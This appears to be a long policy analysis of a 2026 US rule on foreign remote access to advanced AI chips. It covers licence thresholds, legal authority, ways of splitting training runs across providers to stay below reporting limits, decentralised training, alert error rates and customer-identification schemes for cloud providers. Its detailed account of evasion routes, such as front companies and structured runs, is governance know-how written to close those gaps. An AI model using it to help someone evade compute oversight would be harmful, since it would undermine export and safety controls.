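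**Changes of use.** A data centre might have no Chinese customers when its chips arrive but take on a large one a year later. BIS treats that change as a new transfer within the country, so whoever has the chips needs a licence even if they had no part in the original sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers who ship without a licence must tell recipients about this requirement. No one has to notify BIS when a customer's ownership changes, so the operator has to keep checking who owns its customers.

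**Existing rentals.** Data centres that already provided "significant" compute to companies from restricted countries must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 (90 days from 19 November 2026), or they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift or define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind.

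The rule exempts compute that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems. The owner must have designed the system, and must use it, exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things, and the system must not generate new content. The exemption is narrow as written, but a customer could use the same chips to train a language model at night.

### A second test with no minimum size

BIS says that another provision, section 744.23, has prohibited some of these rentals since 2023. It requires a licence to export chips "for" a company from a restricted country. According to BIS's notes on the new rule, this includes chips for a data centre where such a company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning that it uses more than half of the total compute. The provision also covers chips that the company bought, directly or indirectly.

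The two tests catch different rentals. In the table, all the users are Chinese companies and all the chips are H100s abroad.

| Chips in the data centre | Chips that Chinese companies use | Above 12 million TPP? | One company above half? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 600, by one company | No (9.5 million) | Yes |
| 20,000 | 5,000, by one company | Yes (79 million) | No |
| 3,000 | 600 each, by three companies | Yes (28.5 million) | No |
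| 20,000 | 700, by one company | No (11 million) | No |

The 50% test covers small data centres that mainly serve one Chinese customer, while the TPP test covers large customers of even larger clouds. In the last case, a Chinese company can use 700 chips without triggering either test.

The result of the 50% test could also depend on what "data centre" means, because that sets the denominator. A company might use all the chips in its racks but only a tenth of the compute in the building. If "data centre" means the building, an operator could bring a customer below half by placing that customer in a bigger building. If it means the operator's own equipment, a company like Indosat would have to count only its own racks.

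### Licences for five countries, and possibly the UAE

Advanced chips now need a licence to enter or move within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion to prohibited users especially high in these countries. Roughly 40 other countries were already subject to such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Commerce Department can add more countries after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

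Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent keep their exemption in the five countries only if BIS receives monthly reports. WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster say the supplier files them, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipient does. The reports contain detailed product information, which should help BIS record which chips went to which American company, but they aren't a list of the people renting those chips.

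The exemption also leaves American cloud companies subject to section 744.24. Amazon or Microsoft could import 1,000 H100s into Johor without a licence, but would need one to rent them to a Chinese company.

Law firms' accounts of the rule differ on the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight reports a separate licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster and Katten mention only the five countries.

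There is good reason to take Holland & Knight's version seriously. The 2023 rule required licences for the UAE but exempted countries in Group A:5, a list of close American partners. Ata reports in *Major US boost for UAE* that the United States added the UAE to that list in July 2026. Under the 2023 formula, the licence requirement would have lapsed, so BIS would have needed a special provision to keep it. The other firms may have left it out because they were summarising the countries that BIS had singled out over diversion.

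This makes a UAE requirement likely, but law firm summaries are not enough to confirm it, because it depends on the wording of section 742.6 as amended by the published rule (Regulation Identifier Number 0694-AK50). Until someone has checked that wording, a coverage map should mark the UAE as unresolved. A wrong entry either way could be serious, given the size of the chip exports that the United States has authorised for the country.

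### How much training fits under the threshold

To convert the threshold into ordinary computing speed, divide it by the bit length:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At 40% utilisation, a little better than the 34% in earlier examples, the chips would perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. The time for a training run follows from that:

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days

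10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about 10.6 years

Training with eight-bit numbers could roughly halve both times. Even so, no one is likely to train a frontier model on a single rental below the threshold, because the leading developers would have more advanced models by the time the run finished.

The threshold looks less restrictive for smaller jobs. A Chinese company could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 39 days on 757 H100s without any licence under section 744.24, as long as the data centre had no other Chinese customers. That is about 1% of the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run, the upper end of what fine-tuning typically takes. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP would also be roughly enough in two years to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today.

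The clause on linked data centres blocks an obvious way to avoid the threshold. Without it, a company could rent just under 12 million TPP at each of 50 connected sites. Together, the sites would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 77 days, if the slow connections between them did not slow the training. The clause counts linked sites together, so the second site would already take the total above the threshold.

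Whether the clause works depends on who can see that the sites are connected. An operator with ten halls knows how they work together. But if a customer rents from ten unrelated cloud providers and connects the machines with its own software, each provider sees only fewer than 758 chips and some encrypted traffic leaving the building. The definition describes facilities that operate as a single pool, so it is unclear whether those ten sites count as linked. If they do, the ten operators may all be unaware of it.

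Knowing who owns the customer matters more than where the threshold is set. Suppose a Singapore company rents 5,000 H100s on behalf of a hidden Chinese parent. If the data centre's operator knows about the parent, it counts 79 million TPP for a Chinese customer, which is more than six times the threshold. If it accepts a false statement of ownership, it counts zero, and would still count zero if the threshold were halved.

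The rule's weak point is therefore its reliance on what companies know. The presumption applies when a data centre fails to provide enough information, so an operator that believes a convincing lie is in a better position than one that admits it does not know. A careful supplier would still question a two-month-old company with no staff that wants thousands of chips, because being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. But a front company with an office, employees and a plausible local shareholder may pass.

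BIS has one tool for such cases, an "is informed" letter notifying an individual company that it needs a licence for specified items going to a particular person or destination. The letter removes any doubt about the company's knowledge, but BIS has to find the suspicious customer first.

### What stays outside even with full compliance

Some compute would remain uncovered if every supplier and data centre obeyed the rule perfectly:

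- **Data centres in the United States.** Chips that stay in the country have not been exported, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not reach compute rented from an American facility. A Chinese company that could not rent 1,000 H100s in Johor without a licence could therefore ask for them in Virginia.
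- **Customers with no tie to a restricted country.** A developer from Switzerland, India or the United States can rent any amount of compute abroad without triggering section 744.24, unless it is working for a company from a restricted country or providing models to one.
- **Chips beyond American jurisdiction.** BIS claims a great deal here. The rule covers foreign servers that contain listed American chips, even when these make up only a small part of the value, and BIS also controls many foreign chips made with American technology. In 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" its regulations. But a legal claim over a Huawei cluster in China will not make its owner send BIS any information.
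- **Rentals below the threshold.** These remain free unless the 50% test applies or BIS has sent a letter.

The first of these is the strangest, because American authorities can inspect a data centre and question its owner far more easily in the United States than in Malaysia. Congress or the Commerce Department would need to use a different power to cover it. The draft federal rule of January 2024 on foreign cloud customers would cover some of these rentals.

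The rule controls access by nationality and does not monitor dangerous training as such. Suppose a Norwegian data centre rents 100,000 H100s to a British developer with no Chinese customers. At 40% utilisation, the developer could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, and nobody would have to tell BIS about the customer or the model under the rule. If the same data centre rented 800 H100s to a Chinese film studio for animation, its chip supplier would need a licence. This makes sense for a rule meant to keep American technology from particular countries, but a regulator looking for large training runs would learn little from the rule.

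Even for Chinese customers, BIS does not receive enough information to keep a running total of each customer's compute. It receives licence applications, reports on recommender systems and monthly reports on some shipments, and companies may also disclose violations. A supplier collects evidence about a data centre's customer checks, but generally hands it over only when BIS asks.

### Whether BIS had the power to write the rule

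BIS has a straightforward argument for controlling new sales. Congress gave it authority over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the agency has long refused exports because of how the recipient would use them. Under section 744.24, BIS follows the same practice by asking a chip supplier about the data centre's customers.

The argument is weaker for a data centre that already has its chips. The data centre sends the Chinese company only the results of a computation, and BIS had said since 2009 that such a service was outside its regulations. BIS now describes the change of customer as a transfer of the chips, although they stay in the same rack with the same owner. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

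The critics' best evidence is that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand the 2018 law to cover foreign adversaries' remote use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule that November. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

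BIS could reply that it wanted the bill to make an existing power explicit. Agencies sometimes ask for laws they don't strictly need. The near-unanimous House vote also suggests that Congress would be willing to fill any gap a court found in the agency's authority, though a vote in one chamber gives the agency no authority.

Whether the licence requirement covered remote users before the new rule is also disputed. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traced the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad to 17 November 2023. In the new rule's notes, BIS adds that the same provision has applied to a data centre's primary remote users all along, and it therefore invites companies that broke it to disclose their violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable.

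Supporters of the rule have not always described the earlier law in the same way. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). If there was a loophole, at least some of the rentals were lawful. Lawyers had said INF Tech's rental complied with the rules of the time, but on BIS's reading, whether it did would depend partly on whether INF used more than half of the data centre's compute.

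A court could reject parts of the rule and keep the rest. If it struck down only the duty on installed chips, suppliers would still have to ask about a data centre's customers before each new sale. But chips already in Indonesia or Malaysia could keep serving Chinese companies, and an operator could change customers after delivery. The number of uncovered chips would fall only as they aged. It may remain unclear which parts of the rule are lawful until BIS penalises a company that goes to court instead of settling.

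### Objections from industry and the work of enforcement

The published objections identify real problems, though most come from law firms that advise chip and cloud companies and so reflect their clients' interests. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. Holland & Knight expects a significant compliance burden for everyone from chip designers to cloud providers. Morrison Foerster says companies should send BIS comments on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites in particular.

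Raising the threshold would help ordinary businesses but weaken coverage of smaller training runs. A clearer definition of linked sites would have very little downside for BIS. BIS could specify whether two unrelated clouds count as linked when a customer connects them, and which of them must find out. The broad reading of indirect access also needs limits, because a data centre cannot realistically trace every company that buys a model from one of its tenants.

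The burden on data centres would be lighter if they had good ownership information. At present, several chip suppliers may ask the same data centre about the same customer and receive answers of different quality. BIS had tried customer checks on a smaller scale in January 2026, when it published licence terms in the Federal Register that required buyers in China to screen for unauthorised remote users.

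The rule also creates more work for BIS, which must decide applications from data centres with existing Chinese customers, review shipments to five more countries and read the monthly reports. Checking whether customers' ownership statements are true is more demanding. If tracing one customer's owners through three countries takes an analyst two weeks, a team of ten can check about 250 customers a year. That would be enough to check the customers with the largest rentals, but not every customer of every foreign cloud provider.

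BIS's recent record gives companies some reason to doubt that it will enforce the rule consistently. It never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and offered no replacement for 18 months. Its announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

Cooperation from host governments will matter, since American officials cannot inspect a data centre in a country such as Thailand without permission. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face measures such as import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This threat might persuade a government to investigate suspicious data centres, but it could also make the government reluctant to report evasion that it has failed to stop.

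Suppliers may restrict sales more than the rule requires. The reported halt in Nvidia server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand would be an example, if the report is accurate and the rule was the reason. A halt would keep new chips from hidden Chinese customers and everyone else, but would provide no information about the chips already there.

BIS can still change the rule, which it issued as an interim final rule so that it could take effect before the public commented. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Data centres with existing Chinese customers must have their licences by 17 February, so they will probably have to comply before BIS has answered the objections.

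## Adding up one customer's compute across accounts, providers and sites

If each provider applies a reporting threshold only to its own records, a run can reach the threshold without anyone reporting it. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a developer splits a 10^26 FLOP run equally among four providers. Each provider sees 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 9,500 H100s for 90 days, which it does not have to report. Only someone with all four invoices can tell that the run was reportable.

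Lowering the reporting threshold is a poor remedy. If a developer can split a 10^26 FLOP run across ten providers, the threshold for each would have to be 10^25 FLOP to guarantee that at least one of them noticed it. With a hundred providers it would have to be 10^24 FLOP, which a company reaches by renting 380 H100s for 90 days. Providers would then report many ordinary customers, and still nobody would be adding up each customer's compute across providers.

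Rented compute should allow more precise controls than chip exports do because regulators can target the most intensive use, as Egan argues in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*. But they can only do that if they know how much compute a customer uses in total. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes a threshold on total operations and says that providers would have to cooperate with one another and with government to limit evasion.

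The period over which providers add up compute also matters. If they start a new tally every January, a customer who uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the second half of one year and the same amount in the first half of the next stays below 10^26 in both years. A rolling total avoids this by counting the two halves together.

### Noticing that separate jobs belong together

Dividing work to stay below a threshold is called structuring, a term from banking, where people split up large transactions to avoid having them reported. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) describe three forms. A developer might train in stages under different accounts, train in several places at once, or disguise the training as something else, such as inference or a climate simulation. They consider the staged form the most straightforward because the technical work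 hardly changes.

Their detection method rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record the hardware, running time, network traffic and amount of computation for each job without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers know which customer is running which job.
- Providers can report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
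- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

The last assumption sets Seferis and Fist's goal, which is to make secret training take three years or more rather than to make it impossible. By then, the leading models would have advanced. This gives less protection against someone who only wants a capability that the leading models already have.

The assumption about the number of providers is weaker than it looks, because few companies could host a whole run of 10^26 FLOP but many more could host part of one. The 2,304 chips that INF Tech rented from Indosat could perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so seven rentals of that size would be enough for the whole run. The assumption should therefore count every provider able to host part of a run, including small clouds.

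Given these assumptions, the method works as follows:

1. **Screen each job.** The provider compares the job's total computation, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers with three limits. A job above all three, or one that the customer declares as training, counts as training. A job above one or two counts as potentially training. The rest drop out. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the screening limit on computation at 10^24, so that pieces of a larger run stay in view.
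2. **Add up jobs that follow one another.** For every period between the customer's first job and its last, the method adds up the remaining jobs that ran in sequence. It flags the customer for inspection if their total computation or average speed is too high.
3. **Add up jobs that run at the same time.** It does the same for simultaneous jobs if they exchange more than a set amount of data.
4. **Combine the two.** A run may have several stages, each spread over several sites.

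The speed limit should be low enough that nobody who stays below it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the limit would be about 10^18 FLOP per second, or 3,100 H100s at 34% utilisation. A company that rented 4,000 H100s for a week would exceed it.

Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real or simulated cloud records. They reasoned about what would happen in each scenario and concluded that the method catches all three forms of structuring, with one exception. Adding fake activity can disguise a job but doesn't reduce the computation it needs. Splitting a run into stages leaves its average speed unchanged. Training in several places at once requires the copies of the model to exchange updates, which the providers can see. The exception is training that needs almost no communication, for instance if a developer could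 train parts of a model separately and join them at the end.

The argument about disguise is convincing for the amount of computation, because the provider bills for the chips whatever they appear to be doing. The argument about stages holds only if the authority knows that the same customer is behind them. The method searches for jobs under one customer's identifier, so two companies with the same hidden owner would be searched separately. The authority therefore has to check who owns each customer first. It could also look for traffic between different customers' jobs, but 10,000 jobs make about 50 million pairs, and every provider would have to share records of where its customers' traffic goes.

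No provider can add up a customer's compute across several clouds on its own. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that a training run split between clouds might be revealed by the volume of data a group of chips exchanges and the internet addresses it communicates with, but considers this difficult unless the clouds share information. It also finds that work on customer identification and workload monitoring is advancing too slowly. Seferis and Fist think sharing the information would be easy, with code numbers in place of names, and that the main obstacle is getting the United States, the EU and China to agree on a procedure.

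Incomplete sharing may be almost useless. In the example with four providers, any three together hold records of only 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If each provider independently has a 50% chance of passing on its records, the authority has a 6% chance of seeing the whole run. If each has a 90% chance, that rises to 66%. Suppose secrecy is worth $5 million to the developer and the penalty for structuring is $50 million. Splitting the run then pays if the chance of detection is below 10%, so the penalty would not deter a developer facing the 6% chance. Providers also have a commercial reason not to share, since a customer they suspect may be a large one and can take its business elsewhere.

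American law did little to change those incentives before the remote access rule. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out in June that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share customer information with the government. The November rule's clause on linked data centres adds connected sites together, but it doesn't add up a single customer's use of unconnected sites.

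### Training across distant sites

Conventional training keeps every copy of the model identical, so all the chips have to apply the same update before any starts the next step. According to *Agora* (2026), this depends on a fast network with a fixed layout, chips of the same kind, and a stable pool of hardware under one owner.

In newer methods, the best known of which is DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before it exchanges anything. It then sends only the changes to its parameters since the round began. The sites combine these changes into a new shared model and begin another round. Sites that exchange results every 30 steps instead of every step communicate a thirtieth as often.

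*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes what it calls the largest training run of this kind over the internet. The run produced a 72-billion-parameter model from about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The table compares this run with the two earlier internet runs that the paper discusses. The compute figures use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token.

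| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of time spent computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 82% |
| Psyche Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Not given |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 94.5% |

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU compute threshold and less than 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did worse than the Meta model on most of the other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are imperfect because the models' data and training recipes differ.

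In each round, the participants spent 20 minutes computing and then about 70 seconds communicating, which gives the 94.5%. That figure doesn't measure how fast the chips ran during the 20 minutes. The published batch size implies that they ran at about 24% of their rated sixteen-bit speed, below the 34% used in earlier examples. Distance may not explain the lower speed, since the organisers fixed the length of the computing period in advance.

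Each participant sent only one in 64 of the values in its update, rounded to two bits. Including the positions of those values, this came to about 2 gigabytes per round. Sending the full update after every step would have taken more than 4,000 times as much data. Each participant also downloaded the updates of up to 19 others, which added up to 37 gigabytes. At 500 megabits per second, which Lidin and colleagues give as each node's limit, the download would take ten minutes rather than 70 seconds, so the limit may apply to each chip rather than each participant.

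These results make part of Seferis and Fist's argument out of date. Seferis and Fist knew of experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters that cut communication about 500-fold, and they expected the traffic of a frontier run to stay conspicuous even after a reduction of 1,000-fold or more. Two gigabytes every 21 minutes is still a regular pattern, but many ordinary businesses upload that much. The participants also exchanged data through online storage instead of sending it to each other directly, so a provider looking for traffic between two groups of chips would have seen each group communicating with a storage company. Connecting the two groups would require that company's records.

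Regular bursts of traffic may not be a reliable sign either. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one at every step, which spreads the traffic evenly. Its eight groups of chips run without waiting for one another, and a central program combines whatever has arrived. A group that falls behind catches up later. The method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training and matched its results on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

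In another of Google's experiments, four groups used one generation of chip and four used another, and the slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest even before the researchers added further variation. Extra chips could also join and leave partway through. Accounts in the same run may therefore use different hardware and overlap for only part of the time. Google's experiments used on the order of a thousand real chips. The larger numbers in the paper, up to 2.4 million, come from simulations of hardware failures.

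Other work is removing the central program. In *SPICE* (2026), each site exchanges a small part of its parameters with many others. When communication was tightly limited, this gave better results than exchanging a larger part with fewer sites. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a public run in 2025 that divided a 7.5-billion-parameter model among participants, so that each held only part of it, and suggests that progress may be more advanced than many researchers realise.

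A single training run can span several sites. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained models across several of their own campuses, and strangers trained Covenant-72B together over the internet, although at a far smaller scale. Nobody has published a run near 10^26 FLOP that used ordinary internet connections between unrelated providers. An authority can still expect the largest runs to use large sites, because that is easier and probably cheaper. But it should not treat a site's capacity as the limit on the size of a run there, and it should add up a customer's accounts even if it sees no fast connection between them.

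One kind of check does not depend on connecting the sites at all. *Verifying Rules on Large-Scale NN Training via Compute Monitoring* (2023) considers inspections of randomly chosen chips, and spreading a run over more chips does not make such inspections less likely to find it. If inspectors check a fraction *s* of all recorded chips and a run uses *N* of them, the chance of checking at least one is:

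1 − (1 − s)^N

If inspectors check one chip in 10,000 at random, they have a 98% chance of drawing at least one chip from a run on 38,000 chips, whether those chips are in one hall or forty. With 20 million recorded chips, they would have to check 2,000. But they can only draw chips that are on the record, and they would need evidence from each chip of whether it had taken part in a large run.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

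Suppose an authority monitors 10,000 cloud customers, of whom five are secretly carrying out runs that they should have reported. Its test flags 90% of such customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

correct alerts = 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

false alerts = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

share of alerts that are correct = 4.5 ÷ 104.5 ≈ 4%

So about 4 in every 100 alerts are correct, even though the test wrongly flags only one in every 100 innocent customers. If the authority tests everyone weekly and the errors are independent from week to week, the test will flag about 41% of innocent customers at least once within a year.

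Real classifiers may have a false-alert rate above 1%. Rahman and Tajdari's rate was 3% after five rounds of trying to defeat their own classifier. At that rate, 10,000 customers would produce about 300 false alerts, and fewer than 2 in 100 alerts would be correct. Many customers also train small models openly and lawfully, so even with a perfect training detector, the authority would still have to find out whose total compute was too large.

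A second signal can help a great deal. Suppose it picks up 80% of the relevant customers and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| Rule for raising an alert | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct | Relevant customers missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First signal only | 4.5 | 100 | 4% | 0.5 |
| Both signals, with independent errors | 3.6 | 5 | 42% | 1.4 |
| Both signals, where the second repeats half the first one's false alarms | 3.6 | 50 | 7% | 1.4 |
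| Either signal | 4.9 | 595 | 1% | 0.1 |

Requiring both signals cuts the number of investigations from about 104 to fewer than 9, but misses nearly three times as many relevant customers. The reduction depends on the signals failing for different reasons. Power draw and chip activity are a poor pair because a busy chatbot service can raise both. A usage record and a check on whether the company has any staff are more likely to fail for different reasons.

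The customer's total compute is probably the best second signal, because it is easy to calculate from billing records that providers already have. If only 300 of the 10,000 customers have used more than 10^24 FLOP and the five relevant ones are among them, testing just those 300 gives 4.5 correct alerts and 3 false ones, so about 60% of the alerts are correct, with no loss of sensitivity. But the authority has to add up each customer's accounts before it applies the cut-off. Otherwise a customer whose compute is split across accounts could fall below the cut-off and never be tested.

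Seferis and Fist prefer to err on the side of caution and assume that unnecessary inspections will cost little, since few companies can afford frontier training. That is true at 10^26 FLOP, but less clearly true at their screening limit of 10^24 FLOP. Using the higher estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents, the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have supplied about 420 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP, or about 42,000 of 10^24 FLOP. A sensitive screen is practical for an authority if the next step is a cheap check of billing records, but not if it is a visit to the customer.

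### Three ways to combine the records

The main difficulty in adding up a customer's compute is knowing which records belong to the same customer and who may see them. The arithmetic is easy. If ten providers each report 1,000 large customers every month, the authority receives 120,000 records a year, which would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet.

| Method | Main cost | Privacy risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
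| Common customer number | Issuing numbers and checking applicants; small changes to each provider's billing system | Moderate: anyone who obtains two providers' records can link them |
| Reports to one authority | A secure database, and staff to resolve doubtful matches | High: one leak exposes every large customer's use of compute |
| Matching of encrypted records | Shared software, management of secret keys and outside audits; errors are harder to correct | Low, if no single party can decode the records |

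**A common customer number** would link a customer's records even if one provider lists it as "Example AI Ltd" and another as "Example Artificial Intelligence Limited". Finance already has one in the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for companies and other organisations. Someone would still have to add up the compute recorded under each number, and a subsidiary with its own number would look like a separate customer unless the register also showed its parent.

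**Reports to one authority** are the simplest way to add up a customer's compute. Each provider would file the customer's number, the type of chip, the chip-hours and the dates. The draft American rule of January 2024 would have required much more. According to Lawfare, providers would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and identify the owners behind each account. They would also have had to report details of large training runs, including the expected compute and the start and finish dates. Rivals and foreign intelligence services would value such a database because it would show which developers were about to train something large. Most of these details aren't needed to calculate a total and could stay with the provider until an alert justified requesting them.

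The draft also covered resellers. An authority needs their reports to identify the final users, but it must then avoid counting the same chips twice. If a hyperscaler reports 1,000 chips rented to a reseller and the reseller reports the same chips under its own ten customers, the total comes to 2,000. Hyperscalers and resellers should therefore report whether each customer uses the chips or rents them out again.

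Matching encrypted records lets providers find a shared customer without showing each other their customer lists. In a simple version, every provider uses the same secret key to turn customer numbers into codes. A separate matching service, which does not have the key, adds up the chip-hours for each code and alerts the authority when a total passes the threshold. The authority then asks the providers concerned for the customer's name.

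The protection fails if the matching service obtains the key, because it could encode every number in a public register and compare the results. Even without names, it could guess who a customer is from an unusually large total. More complex systems can also hide totals that fall below the threshold, but they are harder to build and audit. All versions need accurate customer numbers, because a single wrong digit produces a completely different code and nobody can spot the mistake by eye.

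Within one country, a common customer number and short reports to one authority are probably enough, and mistakes in them are easier to correct. Encrypted matching is more useful between countries. A developer might use 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10^25 in the EU, and neither government is likely to give the other a list of its large compute users. With encrypted records, they could find that this developer's combined total exceeded 10^26 without sharing the rest of their lists.

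## Closing gaps with records: customer checks, shared registers and conditions on chip sales

An authority can add up a customer's compute only if somebody has established who the customer is. Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and Egan and Heim adapted the banks' procedure for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Their full check applies only to customers whose total compute reaches a threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023, and reviewing it regularly.

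### A customer check from order to cut-off

The scheme works as follows:

1. **Identify the company.** The provider collects its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and founding documents, and a list of its directors and senior managers. It also asks for the general purpose of the work and whether the customer will rent the compute on.
2. **Identify the people.** For key staff and owners, it records names, aliases, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity document numbers.
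3. **Verify the answers.** It compares them with government registers at home and abroad.
4. **Screen for risk.** It checks sanctions and export control lists, and a high-risk profile that the government has defined. Warning signs include unexplained funding, close ties to a country of concern and a request for far more compute than the leading models need. The provider reports any match to the government.
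5. **Watch the total.** It counts chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It also looks for changes, such as a customer who ordered chips for inference and seems to be training.
6. **Stop the service.** If a customer reaches the threshold before the provider has finished the check, its access ends.
7. **Keep the file.** The provider records what it supplied or refused above the threshold. American export rules already make companies keep records for five years, which would be a reasonable minimum.

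The warnings work well for customers who accumulate compute slowly. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a company renting 2,000 H100s at 34% utilisation would trigger the first warning after 86 days and reach the threshold after 172. A company renting 40,000 would trigger it after about four days and reach the threshold in under nine, which is too soon to trace owners in three countries. For large orders, the provider therefore has to finish the check before switching on the chips. Egan and Heim think this is realistic because a customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with the sales team in advance.

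A provider's total will also overstate the size of the final training run. Egan and Heim note that developers run experiments during a project, so the project may use two to four times the compute of the final run. A customer planning a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross a threshold of 10^25. This error is harmless if crossing the threshold leads only to an identity check, but the provider's total would be a bad basis for a fine.

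Banks' experience suggests that customer checks could be expensive. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial companies spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They expect compute checks to cost much less because so few customers would reach the threshold. The arithmetic supports them at that level. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8.3 million H100-hours, which cost $25 million at $3 an hour, so a $20,000 investigation would add less than 0.1%. But the same investigation would cost 17 times as much as the weekend rental of eight chips described at the start.

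This is a good argument for two levels of checking. Small accounts would need only a verified name, a payment method and a customer number, while large ones would go through the whole procedure. Egan and Heim suggest a similar split. Having two levels would also protect privacy better, since a cloud company would have no reason to hold the home addresses of a small firm's directors. Large customers have already given most of this information to their banks.

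Providers may still skip the checks if nobody penalises them. American banks largely ignored the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act for more than a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Reports then rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim recommend substantial fines for deliberate violations and rewards for employees who report them.

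### Finding the real owner

A provider that only files a customer's statement that it has no Chinese parent has not verified it. To verify it, the provider has to obtain evidence that the customer did not write, such as an extract from a foreign company register, and trace the ownership of each shareholder up to individual people.

Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which is anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The second criterion covers people who control a company while owning less than 25%. Suppose a man in Shenzhen owns 60% of a Hong Kong holding company, which owns 40% of a provider's customer. His share of the customer is only 24% (0.6 × 0.4), but he decides how the holding company votes, and with 40% of the votes he may well control the customer. A provider that only multiplied percentages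 would miss him, so providers should also ask who pays the bills, who appointed the managers and who will receive the trained model.

Registers of company owners make customer checks easier where they exist. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement for companies to disclose their owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so cloud providers have to investigate many American shell companies without those disclosures.

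A shared service that checks customers could spare small providers the cost of hiring an investigator. It would examine each customer once and issue a certificate that every provider accepts until the customer's ownership changes. The government would need to inspect the service, because a certificate issued carelessly to a front company would let that company buy computing from every provider.

### Passing the duty down a chain of resellers

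If a hyperscaler checks only its direct customers, it doesn't know who a reseller's clients are. Its contract with the reseller can close this gap by requiring the reseller to run the same checks and impose them on any reseller below it, or lose access to the chips. For each client, the reseller would report to the hyperscaler a customer number, the chip-hours used, and whether the client resells the compute (yes or no).

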